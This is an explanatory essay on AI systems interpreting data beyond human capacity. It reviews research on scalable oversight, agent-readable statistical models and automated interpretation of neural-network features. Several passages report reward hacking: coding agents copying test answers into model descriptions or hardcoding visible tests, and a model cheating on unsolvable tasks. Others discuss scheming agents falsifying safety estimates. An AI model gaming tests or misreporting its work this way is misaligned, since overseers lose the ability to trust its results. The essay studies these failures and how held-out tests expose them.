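# AI interpretation of data beyond human capacity, and how people could check it

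## What it means for a machine to interpret data beyond human capacity

Data interpretation means drawing conclusions about the world from recorded observations, as doctors do with blood tests and statisticians do with censuses. For most of the history of computing, machines did the arithmetic while people chose the method and decided what the numbers meant. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do all three, and some researchers expect them to draw correct conclusions from data that no person could have reached. The phrase "superhuman interpretation" refers to such conclusions. People must still decide whether to believe them, which is difficult when nobody could have worked them out.

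### From a table to a conclusion

Suppose a woman looking for a flat copies two hundred rental adverts into a table. Each row is a flat, and the columns give the monthly rent, the floor area and the walking time to the nearest station. She then fits a model, which means that she has a computer search for the numbers that bring a formula as close as possible to the rents in her table. The result might be:

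rent = £300 + £12 × (square metres) − £10 × (minutes to the station)

For a flat of 50 square metres, eight minutes from a station, the formula predicts a rent of 300 + 600 − 80, or £820. She can test this kind of prediction by looking up the rent of a flat that was not in her table. She might also conclude that a new station would push up the rents around it. Looking up more flats won't show whether that is true, because the railway may have built its stations in districts that were already expensive. Her formula would then still predict rents well, even though her conclusion was false.

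Researchers confuse explanatory and predictive models often enough that Shmueli (2011) devoted an article, *To Explain or to Predict?*, to separating them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model trained on hospital records that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The prediction was correct, but those patients died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that mistook the prediction for an explanation and let asthma patients wait would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. Lipton also points out that the link between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the data include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who reads only the finished formula can't tell that a different choice of variables would have reversed the link.

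So a record of good predictions only partly shows whether a machine can interpret data better than people can.

### Volume, perception and concepts

"Superhuman" covers several different abilities. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, traces them to computing power, new ways of reasoning over what people already know, or knowledge that people lack. For data interpretation, it helps to classify them by what stops a human reader, because each obstacle calls for a different kind of evidence. There may be too much material, the signal may be one that human senses don't detect, or the pattern may require a concept that nobody has.

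The simplest way for data to exceed human capacity is by volume. A person can read any single page, but nobody has enough years to read them all. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) created a small version of this situation in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They asked people questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but gave them only five minutes, so they had to rely on a language model to find the relevant facts. With another half hour, the same people could have managed without the model. People could test a machine's reading of a million documents in a similar way, by slowly reading a sample and comparing the results. If the machine reports something rare, it can cite the relevant documents for a person to open. Claims of absence are harder to check, since "no record in this archive mentions the drug"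 gives the checker no document to open, and a modest sample could easily miss the one exception.

Perception is different because people cannot overcome its limits by taking more time. Neural networks (the layered numerical models on which modern AI runs) respond to details that people cannot see. Lipton mentions a well-known demonstration in which researchers altered images too slightly for people to notice, and the networks then misclassified them. That was a defect, but the same sensitivity could pick up something real. Good evidence for this would need an independent record of the right answers, such as diagnoses that a laboratory later confirmed. If the machine matches that record on cases outside its training data, while trained people looking at the same images do no better than guessing, then the images contain a signal that people miss. People can establish that the signal exists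 without seeing it, but identifying it is much harder because the machine may have picked up the make of the scanner instead of the disease. Testing the machine on images from another hospital is the obvious way to find out.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that helps with a task and contains nothing superfluous. To count as a find, a concept had to be novel, with information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and teachable, so that another program chose moves better after learning it. They then tested the concepts on four top grandmasters, who improved at the relevant positions after studying examples. This is about as good as evidence for an unfamiliar concept gets, but it only works for concepts that people can learn. Schut and colleagues themselves describe what they found as outside existing human knowledge but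 within human grasp. A concept that no person could ever learn would fail the grandmaster test by definition, and the only thing anyone could observe is that the machine keeps winning.

Chess games have winners, and Schut and colleagues chose the game partly because its ground truth, the correct answer used to score a claim, is far easier to establish than it is at the frontiers of science or medicine. Most interesting datasets are more like medicine, where ground truth is hard to establish.

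### Agents, and models that people can read

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task in many steps, running code and using other software as it goes. In agentic data science, an agent chooses the method of analysis, runs it and writes the conclusion. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the user supplies only a dataset and a question in ordinary language, and the agent returns a finished analysis with a choice of model, statistical tests and a written summary. Publicly available products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can do this.

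The agent makes dozens of small decisions before it produces that summary. With the rental adverts, it would have to decide whether to drop the flats with no stated floor area and whether to add a column for the district. The second decision could determine the answer to the question about the new station. Rewolinski and colleagues warn that a report built on a bad decision looks just as polished and defensible as one built on a good decision. The user also can't check the report against a known answer, because in data science people rarely know the true conclusion in advance.

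The older protection against bad readings was to keep the model simple enough for a person to read. Over several decades, statisticians and computer scientists developed a family of such models, including short equations like the one for rents, small decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a number), rule lists, and additive models, which give each column its own curve and sum the results. They wanted these models to be simulatable, which for Lipton means that a person can take the input and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that produces the prediction. The rent formula easily meets this standard, but a formula of the same type with five thousand columns does not. Lipton therefore denies that equations or trees are interpretable by nature, since a deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. He also notes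 that someone may follow one path through a tree in seconds but have no hope of surveying the whole tree. In practice, researchers make models simulatable by limiting their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its trees and searches for equations short enough to inspect directly.

Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude, a bound that holds only for human readers.

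In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (May 2026) measure simulatability with a language model as the reader instead of a person. They give the language model the printed text of a fitted model, something like the rent formula with a few extra lines, and ask it what the fitted model would predict in various cases. The share of questions it answers correctly is the agent interpretability score. They then have a coding agent try to invent new kinds of statistical model that raise this score while still predicting well. The phrase "potentially superhuman interpretation of complex data" comes from the last sentence of the paper's discussion, which forecasts what such tools will make possible as language models get better at parsing structured models. None of the paper's experiments tests this forecast. The closest one grades agents' analyses by comparing them with analyses by human experts,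 so an interpretation that went beyond the experts' would probably receive a lower grade.

Two papers use similar terms for nearly opposite ideas. Singh and colleagues use "agentic interpretability tools" to mean tools whose output agents read. A year earlier, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, used "agentic interpretability" to mean a language model teaching a person about itself over a long conversation while keeping track of what that person understands so far. Kim and colleagues want people to end up understanding more, and they accept that the method suits cooperative models better than deceptive ones. An agent interpretability score can rise without any person understanding anything new, and Singh and colleagues say they do not know how well it tracks what humans can follow.

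### Finding an answer and checking it

This would not be very worrying if answers that are hard to find were always easy to check, but only some are. Few people could say offhand which two whole numbers greater than one multiply to give 8,051, but anyone told "83 and 97" can confirm it with a pencil. In such cases, a checker can be certain of an answer despite being much less capable than whoever or whatever found it. The claim about the new station is harder to check, because someone would have to go back over every decision in the analysis, or build the station and wait.

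*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as mathematical proofs, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks do not, but people can still judge some of them reliably. For example, people can recognise a photograph of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, and the paper places much of scientific judgement in this group. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence, until the experiments of 1887 and then Einstein's theory of 1905 dislodged it. Deciding what a complicated dataset implies is often a fuzzy task of this second kind.

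One response is to work only on problems where success can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) explicitly takes this approach. Its agents work on faults in language models, such as deception and flattery, for which public tests exist, so repairs can be judged by a test fixed in advance rather than by impression. The weakness of this approach is reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it turns off its vision. Current systems do similar things. Bowkis and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given coding tasks that had no solution. Singh and colleagues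 found that some of their evolved models printed the answers to the test questions inside their own descriptions, which they discovered because they had held other questions back.

The checker's problem is generally called scalable oversight, a term with two definitions. In the 2016 definition, from Amodei and colleagues, the designer knows what a good result is, or can find out by asking someone, but does not have time to check often. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, and its owners could settle every doubtful case if it were practical to interrupt them each time. An archive too large to read poses the same problem. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand," which means the checker may lack the ability to judge the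 result. An invisible signal or an unfamiliar concept poses this second problem, and hiring more human reviewers would not be enough to solve it.

Whether human reviewers will first run short of time or of understanding is an empirical question. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that it will be time, because the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it exceeds what an expert could understand. Part of their evidence is testimony from people inside AI laboratories, such as the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. A few individual remarks can't show how common this is, and they concern programming in general. But an agent's data analysis is a program, so a person who no longer reads the code isn't checking most of the decisions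 that produced the conclusion.

AI may soon interpret the evidence about whether AI itself is safe, which is why these questions arise in discussions of catastrophic risk. A leading proposal for controlling systems far more capable than people is to give AI agents a growing share of the safety research. They would run the experiments, read the results and eventually help estimate how likely the next system is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own objective. An agent that was itself scheming could falsify the estimate, but Bowkis and colleagues focus on agents with no such intent and argue that they could still cause a disaster. Training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents that share the same training also share blind spots, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one.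 Some of the arguments may be impossible for any human to follow. Bowkis and colleagues are reasoning about a future research programme, not an observed failure, and they acknowledge that experts dispute how much danger such systems pose. Science usually corrects its mistakes through later experiments or real-world events, but they argue that here the correction might come only after a company had deployed a dangerous system in the belief that it was safe.

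## Experiments that build data tools for machine readers

The forecast of superhuman interpretation comes at the end of an experiment on the text that a statistical program prints after fitting a model. Programmers designed these printouts, and the accompanying charts, for people. AI agents must use the same output, and Singh and colleagues, of Microsoft Research and the National University of Singapore, suspected that this made the agents' analyses unreliable. So they had a coding agent redesign both the statistical models and the printouts for a language model to read.

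### The agent interpretability score

They first needed to measure how readable a model is to a machine. Each of their tests starts with artificial data from a known formula, such as y = 3x0 + 2x1 plus random noise, with a third column, x2, that has no effect. A program fits a model to these data and prints it. For ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear equation, the printout contains this line:

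y = 2.98x0 + 1.97x1 + 0.03x2 + 0.01

A language model then receives the printout and one question, with no access to the data or the code. In most of the experiments, the language model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. A grading program compares its answer with the correct one, which comes from either the fitted model or the formula that generated the data, and marks it right or wrong, with some tolerance for numerical error. The fitted model's agent interpretability score is the fraction of tests passed, so passing 30 out of 43 gives a score of about 0.70.

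One question might be what the model predicts when x0 is 2 and the other columns are 0. The reader has to multiply 2.98 by 2 and add 0.01, which gives 5.97. An inverse question might be which value of x0 would produce a prediction of 8.95, again with the other columns at 0. Subtracting 0.01 and dividing by 2.98 gives 3.0. Both answers follow from the same line of text, but across all the models in the main runs, GPT-4o passed the basic prediction test 90% of the time and the basic inverse test only 25% of the time. A small decision tree can make the inverse question easier because it lists its possible predictions at the ends of its branches. The score therefore depends on both what information a printout contains and how that information is arranged.

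Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests of six kinds. They let the coding agent see 43 of them while it worked (the development set) and held back the other 157.

| Kind of test | What it asks | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which columns matter, and in which direction | 6 | 26 |
| Point simulation | What the model predicts for a given row | 17 | 26 |
| Sensitivity analysis | How the prediction moves when an input changes | 6 | 26 |
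| Counterfactual reasoning | Which input would produce a given prediction | 2 | 26 |
| Structural understanding | How compact the model is, and where its thresholds lie | 2 | 26 |
| Complex function simulation | What the model predicts when the data follow curves, thresholds or interactions | 10 | 27 |

The paper describes this as a random split, but a random split would be very unlikely to put 26 or 27 tests of every kind in one set and between 2 and 17 of each in the other. The appendix also calls the 157 tests "new", so they may have been added later. That would make them a stricter check in one way, because they give far more weight to inverse questions, but a model could then score worse on the held-out set without having cheated on the development set.

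### The search for readable models

A program that predicts the same rent for every flat is easy to read but useless, so the search also scored each model on its predictions for 65 public datasets, using at most 1,000 rows and 50 columns from each. (The list includes one dataset, cpu_act, three times.) Singh and colleagues fitted each model to 80% of the rows and measured its error on the rest. They then ranked all the models on each dataset, averaged each model's ranks across the datasets, and scaled the averages so that values near 0 are best and 1 is worst.

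The search is an example of autoresearch, in which an agent keeps rewriting a program to improve its score. The agent, either Claude Code or Codex, starts with a single file containing a simple model. It edits the code to try an idea, runs both evaluations, checks whether the scores have improved, saves the scores and the code, and starts again. A log of every attempt serves as its memory and starts with the scores of ordinary methods. The agent is instructed to try new kinds of model instead of known ones with different settings, and never to pause and ask whether it should go on. If it stops anyway, it automatically receives the message "Continue." Most runs went through 50 to 200 rounds. Repeating the Claude Code part would take about three months of a $100 subscription.

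Nine runs produced 467 evolved models, which Singh and colleagues compared with 16 existing methods. With the existing methods, users had to choose between good predictions and a readable printout. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to handle tables, had the best rank for prediction, 0.16, but an interpretability score of only 0.17. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear equation, scored 0.69 for interpretability but predicted much less well. An evolved model called HingeEBM predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, with a rank of 0.19, and scored 0.71 for interpretability. Another, TeacherStudentRuleSpline, scored 0.80 but had a worse rank, 0.36. Models from one of the runs also kept their advantage on 16 datasets not used in the search.

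### When the printout and the predictor part

HingeEBM gets its unusual pair of scores by predicting with one model and printing a simpler one. It first fits each column with a line that can bend at two points. If enough error remains, it adds an explainable boosting machine (EBM) to reduce that error with a more flexible curve for each column. The predictions use both parts, but the printout leaves out the EBM and flattens each bent line into a single slope.

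In one demonstration, Singh and colleagues fitted HingeEBM to artificial data in which x2 adds 1.5 per unit above zero but only 0.3 per unit below it. It printed the following equation:

y = 1.9688x0 + 0.5194x1 + 1.5351x2 − 0.1190

If x2 is −2 and the other columns are 0, the formula behind the data gives −0.6, while the printed equation gives −3.19. Someone relying on the printout would think x2 had the same effect at every value, and would overstate it fivefold for negative values. The actual predictor does better, because the hidden EBM captures the change in slope. The paper describes the printed slope as approximating an average effect, but 1.54 is almost exactly the slope above zero. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", though neither part of the model uses that method.

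Singh and colleagues describe this design openly, and it is defensible. Every summary leaves something out, and statisticians often approximate a complicated model with a line. But the agent reading the printout isn't told that it is an approximation, and the approximation hardly affects the interpretability score. Two of the other evolved models show this. SmartAdditive prints a full table of values for any column whose effect is far from a straight line, so its text stays fairly close to its predictions. Its interpretability score is 0.73, and its rank is a mediocre 0.62. HybridGAM uses the same style of printout but adds a hidden random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to the predictions. That improves the rank to 0.29 and lowers the interpretability score only to 0.68.

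One likely reason is that the two numbers come from different data. HingeEBM's 0.19 comes from testing the full predictor on the 65 public datasets, while its 0.71 comes from testing the printed equation on small artificial problems. Many of those problems follow a straight line, so a hidden model has little to correct. The paper doesn't report how much the printed equations differ from the full predictor's output on the public datasets, which a user would need to know. The printout is also only slightly better than ordinary least squares. Its score of 0.71 amounts to about three more correct answers out of 157, as one might expect from a linear equation.

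Several runs arrived at this design independently, so it is probably a natural way to raise both scores. An agent could guard against it by running the predictor on a few dozen real rows and comparing the results with the printed equation. Another option is to build models in which the readable part does all the predicting. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, repeatedly show a coding model some labelled examples and ask it for the next rule in a set. The finished set of rules is the classifier, with no second model. They report that this approach is competitive with the best existing rule-learning methods on tables and often beats them, especially with few training examples. However, they measure quality by error on test data and assume that a compact set of rules is readable.

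### Printing the answers

The evolved models that printed test answers in their descriptions were more blatantly misleading. The coding agent could read the 43 development tests in full, and it sometimes copied the answers into the descriptions despite an instruction not to. Codex at its highest effort setting did this the most.

Singh and colleagues argue that most of the evolved models are still genuine, citing a correlation of 0.65 between development and held-out scores. But they calculated it from 228 models after excluding those whose held-out scores were far below their development scores. Removing the points that disagree most will raise almost any correlation, and they give no figure for the full set. Even at 0.65, development scores account for only about 42% of the variation in held-out scores. The held-out scores themselves, such as HingeEBM's 0.71 and TeacherStudentRuleSpline's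 0.80, are better evidence.

This behaviour also occurs outside statistical models. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Codex and Claude Code worked in a similar loop on Quran recitation data. The results supported earlier findings that both agents sometimes hardcode answers to a visible test and that held-out tests expose this. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests seven agents for the same behaviour. Each agent tries to raise a public score while it has access to the correct answers, which its instructions allow it to use only through the official scoring program.

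Singh and colleagues suggest that future versions could keep the questions behind an interface, so that the agent sees only its score. That should make copying much harder, but it wouldn't do much about HingeEBM, whose advantage comes from a simple printout and a hidden predictor and doesn't depend on access to the particular questions.

### Changing the reader

The models had also evolved to suit GPT-4o, so their scores might reflect GPT-4o's habits more than readability in general. To check this, Singh and colleagues had two other language models take the tests on 41 of the models. The new scores correlated well with the old ones, at 0.83 for GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The order of the models was therefore fairly stable, though the scores changed a lot. Under GPT-5.4, TabPFN and the ordinary EBM fell almost to zero, and gradient-boosted trees, another method that predicts well,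 fell from 0.53 to 0.15. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printout lacked the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly.

HingeEBM scored 50% with GPT-5.4 as the reader. The appendix describes the tests behind this figure as the development set in one place and the held-out set in another, so it is unclear how much of the gap from 71% is due to the stricter reader.

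They also repeated the whole search with GPT-5.4 as the reader. The best new models scored between 0.71 and 0.73, compared with 0.69 for ordinary least squares. Most were small trees, variations on linear regression, or programs that pick a simple model for each dataset. With this more careful reader, the search still found improvements, but they were closer to the kinds of model statisticians already had.

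A language model may also be able to answer questions about a model without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using classifiers that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by occupation. They asked language models to predict the classifiers' outputs on examples chosen so that the classifiers were wrong half the time. A reader that always gave the true category would agree with the classifier in 50% of cases. On several datasets, language models agreed more than 70% of the time when they had seen only the task and the names of the categories. Adding explanations made little difference. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", the best "explanation" was one that just named the category the classifier had chosen. They tested only language models with up to 15 billion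 parameters, which is small by current standards, and tested them without extended reasoning.

The first problem affects the tests in the Agentic-imodels experiment less, because a column name like x0 gives the reader no outside knowledge to draw on. But some questions have only a few plausible answers, and TabPFN's 0.17 probably comes partly from guessing. Asking every question once without the printout would show how much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes a similar comparison between a model trained to imitate another with the help of explanations and one trained to do so without them. It also treats the results as a rough guide to how useful explanations are to people, citing earlier work that found a positive correlation between the two. That may be reasonable for explanations written for people, but it is a bigger assumption for printouts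 that an agent has adapted to one language model over a hundred rounds.

### Better analyses on BLADE

To test whether readable models help agents produce better analyses, Singh and colleagues used *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark based on real research questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Competent analysts can answer such a question in several defensible ways, so Gu and colleagues recruited 11 trained analysts, who worked independently and recorded each of their decisions. The analysts then judged one another's choices, along with alternatives suggested by GPT-4, and the choices they accepted became the standard. Gu and colleagues scored agents on how well their choice of variables, their methods of computing them and their statistical models matched this standard. Most language models at the time produced basic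 analyses and covered less than 13% of the accepted statistical models.

Singh and colleagues replaced this matching with a simpler method, in which GPT-4o compared each finished analysis with the experts' version and gave it marks from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. They used 13 datasets, one more than the original paper describes. Four agents analysed every dataset under four conditions. In the first, they had standard statistical tools. In the second, they also had a package of ten evolved models and a file explaining how to use it. The other two were controls, in which the same prompt recommended an existing package for interpretable models, either imodels or interpretML. Each agent ran each analysis three times, and GPT-4o marked each attempt three times.

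| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

The paper reports that every agent improved on all 13 datasets, but its detailed results contain one exception, a drop from 7.9 to 7.7 for Copilot with Sonnet, which is well within the margin of error.

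The gain was smallest for Codex, the strongest agent, partly because it had less room to improve. The other three agents ended up roughly where Codex had started, so the evolved models seem to have mostly helped weaker agents write analyses that a stronger agent could already write with standard tools. If so, the benefit may shrink as agents get better, contrary to the forecast of superhuman interpretation, in which such tools become more powerful.

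The controls rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any recommended package would have helped. Recommending imodels or interpretML changed the scores by between −2.4% and +3.4% for the three agents whose figures appear in the text. However, the controls can't separate the effect of the evolved models from that of the instruction file that came with them. The file was written for this experiment and may have suited the agents better than a general package's documentation.

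The marking is another weak point, since GPT-4o judged the final analyses and was also the reader that most of the models had evolved to suit. An agent that quotes the tidy coefficients GPT-4o can read easily might well receive higher marks from it. The checks with GPT-5.4 and Haiku covered only the reading tests, so they don't rule this out. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased, but point out that having an expert analysis to compare against made its job easier.

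Other research gives some support to marking by language models. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), human annotators judged 450 answers to data-analysis questions without seeing a language model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on 419. But those were yes-or-no decisions with a known answer, and marks for completeness and clarity depend much more on taste. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), which compares human and machine marking of statistical reports, is closer to the BLADE setting. The marks were close overall, but for how well the reports discussed the limitations of their data, people gave an average of 0.94 and the language model 0.75. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve kinds of bias and finds that even strong judges remain susceptible to several of them. Such biases seem unlikely to explain a rise of three points out of ten, but they might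 explain Codex's smaller gain of 0.64.

Singh and colleagues also don't show whether the models with the highest interpretability scores led to the best analyses. Their discussion refers to a strong correlation between held-out scores and later performance, but their results don't include one. The BLADE agents received all ten models as a single package, so no model has its own BLADE result to compare with its score.

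They do offer a few examples of how the models helped. On a dataset about mortgage lending in Boston, HingeEBM's printed coefficients drew attention to a small effect of gender, and the average mark for Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. This is a real improvement if the standard analysis found the same thing. But the reading tests check only whether an agent has understood the fitted equation. As with the rent formula and the new station, that can't show whether lenders treated women differently.

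An agent needs some information that the fitted model doesn't contain. *Scientific Data Skills* (2026) focuses on the data, arguing that agents with good tools may still misread a file if the explanation of its contents is scattered across separate documents. It proposes packaging each dataset with its own background knowledge and instructions for agents.

### Why expert agreement can't reveal superhuman interpretation

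GPT-4o grades each BLADE analysis against the experts' version, so it would probably mark down a true finding that all the experts had missed. The way the benchmark was built makes this more likely. Gu and colleagues asked their analysts to judge decisions suggested by GPT-4, and the analysts agreed on only 27% of the suggested data transformations and 13% of the suggested variables. Many of the disputed suggestions never entered the standard. Most of these were probably bad, but the same procedure would also have removed a good idea that the experts didn't recognise.

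Even agreement with the experts may overstate what an agent can work out for itself. Rewolinski and colleagues, who ran their sanity checks on BLADE data, warn that language models may have seen these datasets during training, because the datasets come from published research.

The reading tests are also limited because a patient person with a calculator could work out many of the answers, which come from short formulas or fitted models with no more than 20 columns. No people took the tests, so nobody knows whether GPT-4o reads these printouts better or worse than a person does. Its results were not obviously superhuman. It succeeded 24% of the time on a development test that asked for a prediction from twelve active columns, although this average includes models whose printouts were hard or impossible to use.

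Singh and colleagues searched for models that machines could read, and the successful ones were strictly limited in size, with at most a few columns, a handful of bends or a very shallow tree. One of the ten in the final package is just a decision tree with four leaves. Existing methods whose printouts grow with the data, such as EBM, had some of the worst scores. Longer, denser printouts might have been expected if machines could already read models too complicated for people, but most of what the search produced would have suited people about as well as machines.

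## Experiments in which agents explain the inside of neural networks

The statistical models in those experiments were small enough for a patient person to read, but the inside of a language model is not. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers called an activation. A person who looks at an activation sees only the numbers. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ran about 3,900 documents through a model and collected 26 million activations from a single layer. Researchers now give such data to agents and ask them what it means.

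### From activations to features

The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning, because the network spreads each piece of information over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations in a more readable form. *SAGE* (2025) sets out the standard version. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list f, and a decoder uses f to build x̂, a copy of the original. With the constants combined, the two steps are:

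f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Cf + d

Training adjusts A, b, C and d, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term measures how far the copy is from the original. The second adds up the entries of f and multiplies the sum by a constant, λ, so the autoencoder does best when it copies x accurately with most of f at zero. Each position in f is called a feature, and a feature is active on a token when its entry is above zero.

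Training a sparse autoencoder does not label its features, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes some with about 16,000 features for a single layer. The usual automated method is to find the passages on which a feature is most active, mark the relevant tokens, and ask a language model what they have in common. In an example from EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, a widely used program for this, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home". A reader would probably guess that the feature relates to idioms.

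### How a description gets a score

Delphi checks a description of a feature by giving it to another language model, which predicts whether the feature is active in each of a set of sentences. The detection score is the share of correct predictions. In a related measure, fuzzing, particular tokens are highlighted and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. Like the agent interpretability score, both measures use a language model as the reader.

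Suppose a feature is active on words about delay, and an agent describes it as "the word *late*". The scoring model receives ten sentences, five in which the feature is active and five picked at random from other text. Four of the active sentences contain "late", and the fifth mentions an overdue library book. None of the random sentences contains "late". The scoring model gets nine right, so the description scores 90%. But the description also covers "the late Mr Smith" and "a late Rembrandt", on which the feature is inactive. If sentences with those phrases replace two of the random ones, the score falls to 70%, although the description and the feature are the same.

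Random text contains few near misses of this kind, so a description that is too broad can still get a high score on an ordinary detection test. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They propose testing them on sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble sentences that do.

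Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, run the test in the other direction with an agent called DAFI. It has a language model write some sentences that fit the description and others that narrowly miss it, then measures the real feature's activation on both. If A is the share of fitting sentences that activate the feature, and B is the share of near misses that don't, the score is 2AB/(A + B). For "the word *late*", A might be 0.6, because two of five fitting sentences are about dead people and don't activate the feature. B might be 0.8, because one of five near misses is about the overdue book and does activate it. The score would be about 0.69, well below the 90% from the ordinary test.

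### Features that seemed to have no explanation

Some features have resisted every attempt to describe them. This might be because they represent concepts that people lack, which would make them good candidates for superhuman interpretation. In the workshop paper *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) suspected instead that attempts had failed because most earlier studies asked people or language models for a single explanation, with no chance to test and revise it. Their agents form a hypothesis, run new text through the model to see whether the feature responds as expected, and revise the description.

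This gave 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing automated methods on features that were difficult to interpret. The agents also explained some features that the researchers had at first found opaque, including one that is active on tokens representing conceptual parallelism. People can understand and check that description, so in this case the difficulty was in finding it. The researchers raised their estimate of how many features people could eventually understand. But if the agents can't explain a feature either, it remains unclear whether it represents something outside human concepts or is a mixture with no single meaning that the autoencoder happened to produce.

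Even a perfect description of when a feature is active may leave out what the feature does. Researchers can find out by artificially increasing the feature's value and seeing which words the model becomes more likely to produce. Liu and colleagues did this for 215 features whose descriptions had passed their tests. For 70.7% of them, the text that activated the feature differed in meaning from the words it promoted. The two were usually still linked in a sensible way. For example, a feature that is active on tourism made the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. For about 7% of the features, the researchers could not establish any link. One of these was active on the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The description "progress" would score well on a detection test even though it leaves out this effect.

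DAFI scored 91.4% on the activation test, compared with 78.3% for the agent from *SAGE*. However, DAFI receives its scores as it works, has up to ten rounds to improve them, and keeps the best round. If sentences written to fit a description fail to activate the feature, it can write new ones, so some of its advantage may come from fitting the test. DAFI's ratings of how well an explanation connects the two sides have better support. Two experienced researchers rated 40 features without seeing DAFI's ratings. One agreed with DAFI on whether the explanation was good enough in 95% of cases, and the other in 92.5%.

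### Retrieval, probes and planted answers

Balasubramanian and Feizi's agent, HARP, uses a database instead of an autoencoder. The database pairs each of the 26 million activations with the text around the token that produced it. Given a new activation, but not the text behind it, the agent searches for similar ones and reads their texts. If many of them are about music, it averages the matching activations to get a direction, u, which stands for music. This direction also works as a probe, since the dot product of any activation with u measures how strongly music is present. The agent then removes the music from its activation, a, by calculating a − (a·u)u, and searches again. If the results are no longer about music, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

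Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with sparse autoencoders and with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. In one test, each method had to distinguish texts that expressed a concept from closely related texts that avoided it. The measure was the probability that a text with the concept would score higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. HARP reached 0.86, the oracle 0.76 and the autoencoder features 0.69.

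The last figure suggests that automatic descriptions are unreliable. Each of the ten concepts in this test was the automatic label of the autoencoder feature that had to detect it. A feature with an accurate label should detect that concept very well, but these features did worse than probes that HARP built from 25 sentences of its own. Ten labels are a small sample. Some features may respond to only part of what their label covers, but then the label would still be a poor guide to the feature.

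The scoring problem largely disappears if researchers plant the answer themselves. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets that the researchers knew. Balasubramanian and Feizi used 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never state it, and counted a guess as correct if it was the word or something closely related, such as "music" for "song". The oracle was right 80% of the time, HARP 73% and the autoencoder 51%. Balasubramanian and Feizi claim in their abstract that HARP outperforms both alternatives at uncovering secrets, but it did so only in a second test, on models trained to assume that the user is male or female. In that test HARP was right 94% of the time, the oracle 91% and the autoencoder 72%.

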